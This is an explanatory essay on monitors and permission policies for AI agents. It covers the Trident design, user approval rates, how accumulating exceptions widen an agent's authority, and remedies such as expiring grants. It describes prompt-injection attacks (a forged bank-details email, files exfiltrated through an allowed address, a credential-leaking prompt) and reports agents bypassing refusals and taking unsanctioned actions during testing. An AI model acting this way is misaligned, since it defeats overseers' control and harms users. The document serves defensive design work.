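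A successor may itself contain a proof checker for choosing the next version. T can then prove that the successor installs only programs that come with a valid proof of the property, since this too is a fact about its code. But T can't infer from this that every later version will have the property. People can infer it if they assume that T is consistent. If a program violated the property on some input, T could prove the violation by following the program's steps. If T had also proved that the program has the property, T would be inconsistent.

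The seL4 Foundation similarly assumes that the axioms of its logic are consistent, and it makes that assumption outside the kernel. The company can do the same, as long as the property stays fixed and each new version is checked separately. That argument doesn't cover a successor that may install whatever it judges to be a better overseer. If the company wants to change the rules themselves, a person has to decide, because a proof that the new core obeys the old rules can't justify changing them.

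## Who writes the policy, and how exceptions widen it

Every proof about a monitor takes the monitor's rules as given. The fourth condition, that everything the core permits is acceptable, therefore depends on the people who write the rules and later grant exceptions to them. At the web shop, somebody wrote three rules before the agent started work. Rules are harder to write for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

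### Rules that depend on the task

Designers of older systems could often fix the policy at build time, as in LionsOS. Heiser's *seL4* gives the example of a shop's payment terminal, whose designers know in advance which devices it has and what each program does with them. An Android app also does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list its permissions before anyone installs it. Other people can then compare the list with the app's code to check for least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the rights its job requires.

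The access an agent needs changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent has to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent has to read the discussion but no longer needs the right to comment.

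The safest way to change the policy is to clear everything the agent has read and work out new rules from the new request, but the agent then forgets its earlier work. If it keeps its context, any strangers' comments in there could influence the new rules. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's rights.

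Companies have long had a milder version of this problem with their staff. They settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). But an agent receives its task as text, so software can work out permissions when someone assigns it. Designers often use a language model for this because the text is in ordinary language. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may then lead to a request for broader permissions than the user intended.

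### Trident: a model that writes the rules

*Trident* (November 2026) presents a design that lets an untrusted model write rules. In its main example, a user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer. The user asks the agent to do what the email requires, pay from the team account and tell Jane when everything is done. CaMeL couldn't plan this in advance, because the email determines what has to happen. Trident divides the work among three models.

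| Model | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | The user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool descriptions | Writes the rules for this task |
| Planning model | The user's request and short answers about the email | Proposes actions |
| Data model | The email itself | Answers questions in a fixed format |

The policy model finishes before any other model reads the email. It also never receives the planning model's proposals or the monitor's refusals, because these may depend on the email's contents. Otherwise, a sentence in the email could lead the planning model to request a wider rule, and the policy model might write one. Progent, an earlier design, lets a model update the rules after reading tool results. When the user approved every request, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 3.4% to 4.8% for *Trident*.

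#### What the monitor still checks

The administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task. In the example, it permits payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors. The policy model then writes a narrower ceiling for this task. It can't name the payee because it has no information about who the caterer is, so it selects a template that the administrator wrote in advance, which allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account taken from a vendor's official record. The policy model may lower the cap but can't raise it or write its own templates.

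Let A(P) be the set of actions that a policy P allows, in any order. Before the task starts, a deterministic monitor checks that

A(P₀) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

where P₀ is the agent's initial policy. It makes similar checks on sequences of actions and on every account that could fill the template. During the task, an action that passes all the policies goes ahead. If an action passes the root policy but fails a narrower one, the monitor can ask the user, whose approval covers that exact action once. If it fails the root policy, the monitor refuses without asking.

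Suppose the email contains a false notice that the caterer's bank details have changed. The planning model may propose a payment to the new account, but the monitor blocks it because the account number didn't come from the vendor's record. An attacker could still inflate the amount, up to the cap, because no trusted record shows how much the caterer is owed.

The monitor also limits how much the email can influence the plan. The planning model learns about the email only through answers with a fixed number of possible values. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among k options uses log₂ k bits. If answers may use β bits and reports of success or failure may use σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, with the user's inputs and all random choices held fixed. This bound is loose in practice. With 20 bits for answers and 5 for reports, at the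 low end of what typical test runs used, it allows about 34 million courses of action. The root policy is the more useful limit because it applies to every one of them.

#### Results

The developers tested the design on 45 tasks, almost all of which required the agent to base part of its plan on text that could contain an attack. With four models, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack. CaMeL, tested with two of those models, completed less than 10%. No attack on Trident succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The developers avoided the newest models, which already resist many such attacks, so the results measure the design rather than the risk to a current agent.

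In AgentDojo tests of Trident with one of the models, one of 909 attacks succeeded without any mistake by the user. The attack asked the agent to visit a web page, and the monitor allowed it because the developers had written the root policy too broadly, letting any task do so.

#### Whether the policy model is trusted

*Trident* counts the monitor, the approval screen and the root policy as its trusted computing base (TCB), and leaves out all three models. This is correct for the theorem that no action exceeds the root policy, because the theorem holds whatever the policy model writes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rules fit the task. If the policy model copied the root policy into the task's rules, every containment check would pass, and the agent could pay any of the three vendors, regardless of what the user had asked for.

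The policy model therefore enlarges the trusted computing base for anyone who relies on the narrower limits. A company should choose a root policy that it could accept even if the model wrote the worst rules the monitor allows. The deterministic part also has to do more than a simple monitor. Its developers proved theorems about a formal model of it, but verified only selected routines of the actual program.

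### How carefully people approve

Users could write the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group's rate of blocking the excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately.

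Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so the rules settled little in advance. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The groups' set-ups differed in several ways, so the study can't establish why the rules did worse.

In 2011, few Android users read the list of permissions they approved when installing an app. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what the permissions meant.

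An agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

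A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automatic reviewer it was about to make the default. Even so, the result is much closer to Trident's worst case, in which the user approves everything, than to its best case.

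Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. Some prompts showed only a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Refusing a command may not prevent its effect either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued another way.

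### How exceptions accumulate

People who tire of approval prompts create standing exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow any Python program", which permit almost as much.

An exception can also permit more than the person granting it realises. Anthropic's Cowork agent could send data only to a short list of internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the agent doesn't work without it. Outside researchers hid instructions in a file, along with an access key for their own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account through the permitted address. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing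 every function available there.

The web shop could lose its protection through exceptions that are just as easy to justify. Suppose the company grants these three over several months.

| Exception | Reason | What is still true | What the agent can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workspace includes the deploy service's folder | The agent has to correct a faulty setting | The agent writes only in its workspace | Rewrite the deploy service |
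| The deploy service may run repair scripts with the production key | The database needs an urgent fix | Only the deploy service uses the key | Do anything the key allows, by supplying a script |
| A manager signs an approval for the build called "latest", with no end date | Small fixes wait all night for a signature | Every deployment has a signed approval that names a build | Deploy whatever it built last |

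All three rules remain in force. "Latest" does refer to one particular build at any moment, but that build can change. The core still rejects any request that breaks the wording of a rule, but the agent now has a permitted way to do everything the rules were meant to prevent.

If P₀ now stands for what the core permitted on the first day and Eᵢ for what the i-th exception adds, then after n exceptions the core permits

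Pₙ = P₀ ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

Each person who grants an exception compares the exception Eᵢ with the problem at hand. Nobody has to compare the whole set Pₙ with what the company would accept, and the set shrinks only if someone withdraws an exception. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider its practice of giving agents under test open internet access. Some of the agents used that access for unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

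### Remedies and their costs

#### Expiring grants

The company can give every exception an end date. In *Trident*, an approval covers a single action and any new rule disappears when the task ends. Bhushan reports that NIST also emphasised short-lived credentials for agents in August 2026. End dates keep old exceptions from piling up, but people have to renew the ones they still need. Ten exceptions that expire weekly require 520 decisions a year, and people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit. Work also stops if an exception expires while nobody is available to renew it.

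It helps to reduce the number of requests first. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work freely on project files but had no network access by default, which cut permission prompts by 84%.

#### Limits that no approval can exceed

Some attacks reach the agent through the person who approves its actions. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the user for confirmation would have helped little, because the user had supplied the instruction. A fixed block on the outside address or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have worked.

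The root policy in *Trident* is a limit of this kind. Claude Code's automatic mode is also designed never to approve one category of actions, but users can switch modes or run the command themselves, so that limit only slows them down. At the web shop, the core could refuse any approval that doesn't contain the digest of one exact build, which would rule out "latest".

A firm limit also blocks legitimate work that nobody foresaw. If the database fails at night, the company may lose hours of sales while it waits for someone authorized to change the core's settings. If that happens often, people will press for a wider limit or a permanent way around it.

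#### Two-person approval

Requiring two people to approve an exception protects against one who is dishonest or deceived. It does less against habit. If each of two people independently refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance that at least one would refuse is

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

If two signers each examined requests carefully and independently, and each caught 90% of the dangerous ones, together they would catch 99%. The figure would be lower if each assumed that the other had checked. Because a second signature takes up another person's time and delays the work until both signers are available, it is most valuable for rare, important decisions, such as adding a folder to the workspace.

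#### Comparing granted with used authority

The company can periodically list the rights that nobody has used and withdraw them. There may be many to remove: *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. But a right to restore backups may go unused for years and still be essential, so somebody has to understand what each right is for. The same is true of rights in frequent use, because the agent may use the "latest" approval every day without that approval being appropriate.

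Logs also can't reveal what the core would permit if the agent asked. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, test this directly. For each AgentDojo task, their software generates actions that the task doesn't need and asks the defence whether it would allow them. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment, and an unnecessary action uses the same tool to redirect a different payment to an attacker. The score is the share of unnecessary actions that the defence allows, with more weight on the harmful ones:

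(total weight of unnecessary actions allowed) / (total weight of unnecessary actions tested)

The weights run from 1 for reading a harmless file to 27 for an irreversible payment. Two of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested had almost the same score, but the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A company may therefore be able to tighten its policy without losing as much useful work as it fears.

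AgentDojo supplies a correct solution for each task, so researchers can tell necessary actions from unnecessary ones. The web shop would have to write its own list of requests that the system should block. These could include deploying a build that nobody has reviewed, changing the deploy service and running a new script with the production key. After each exception, the company would submit these requests to a copy of the system and check that it still blocked them. The list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and people have to revise it whenever a change in the periphery gives a permitted request a new effect.
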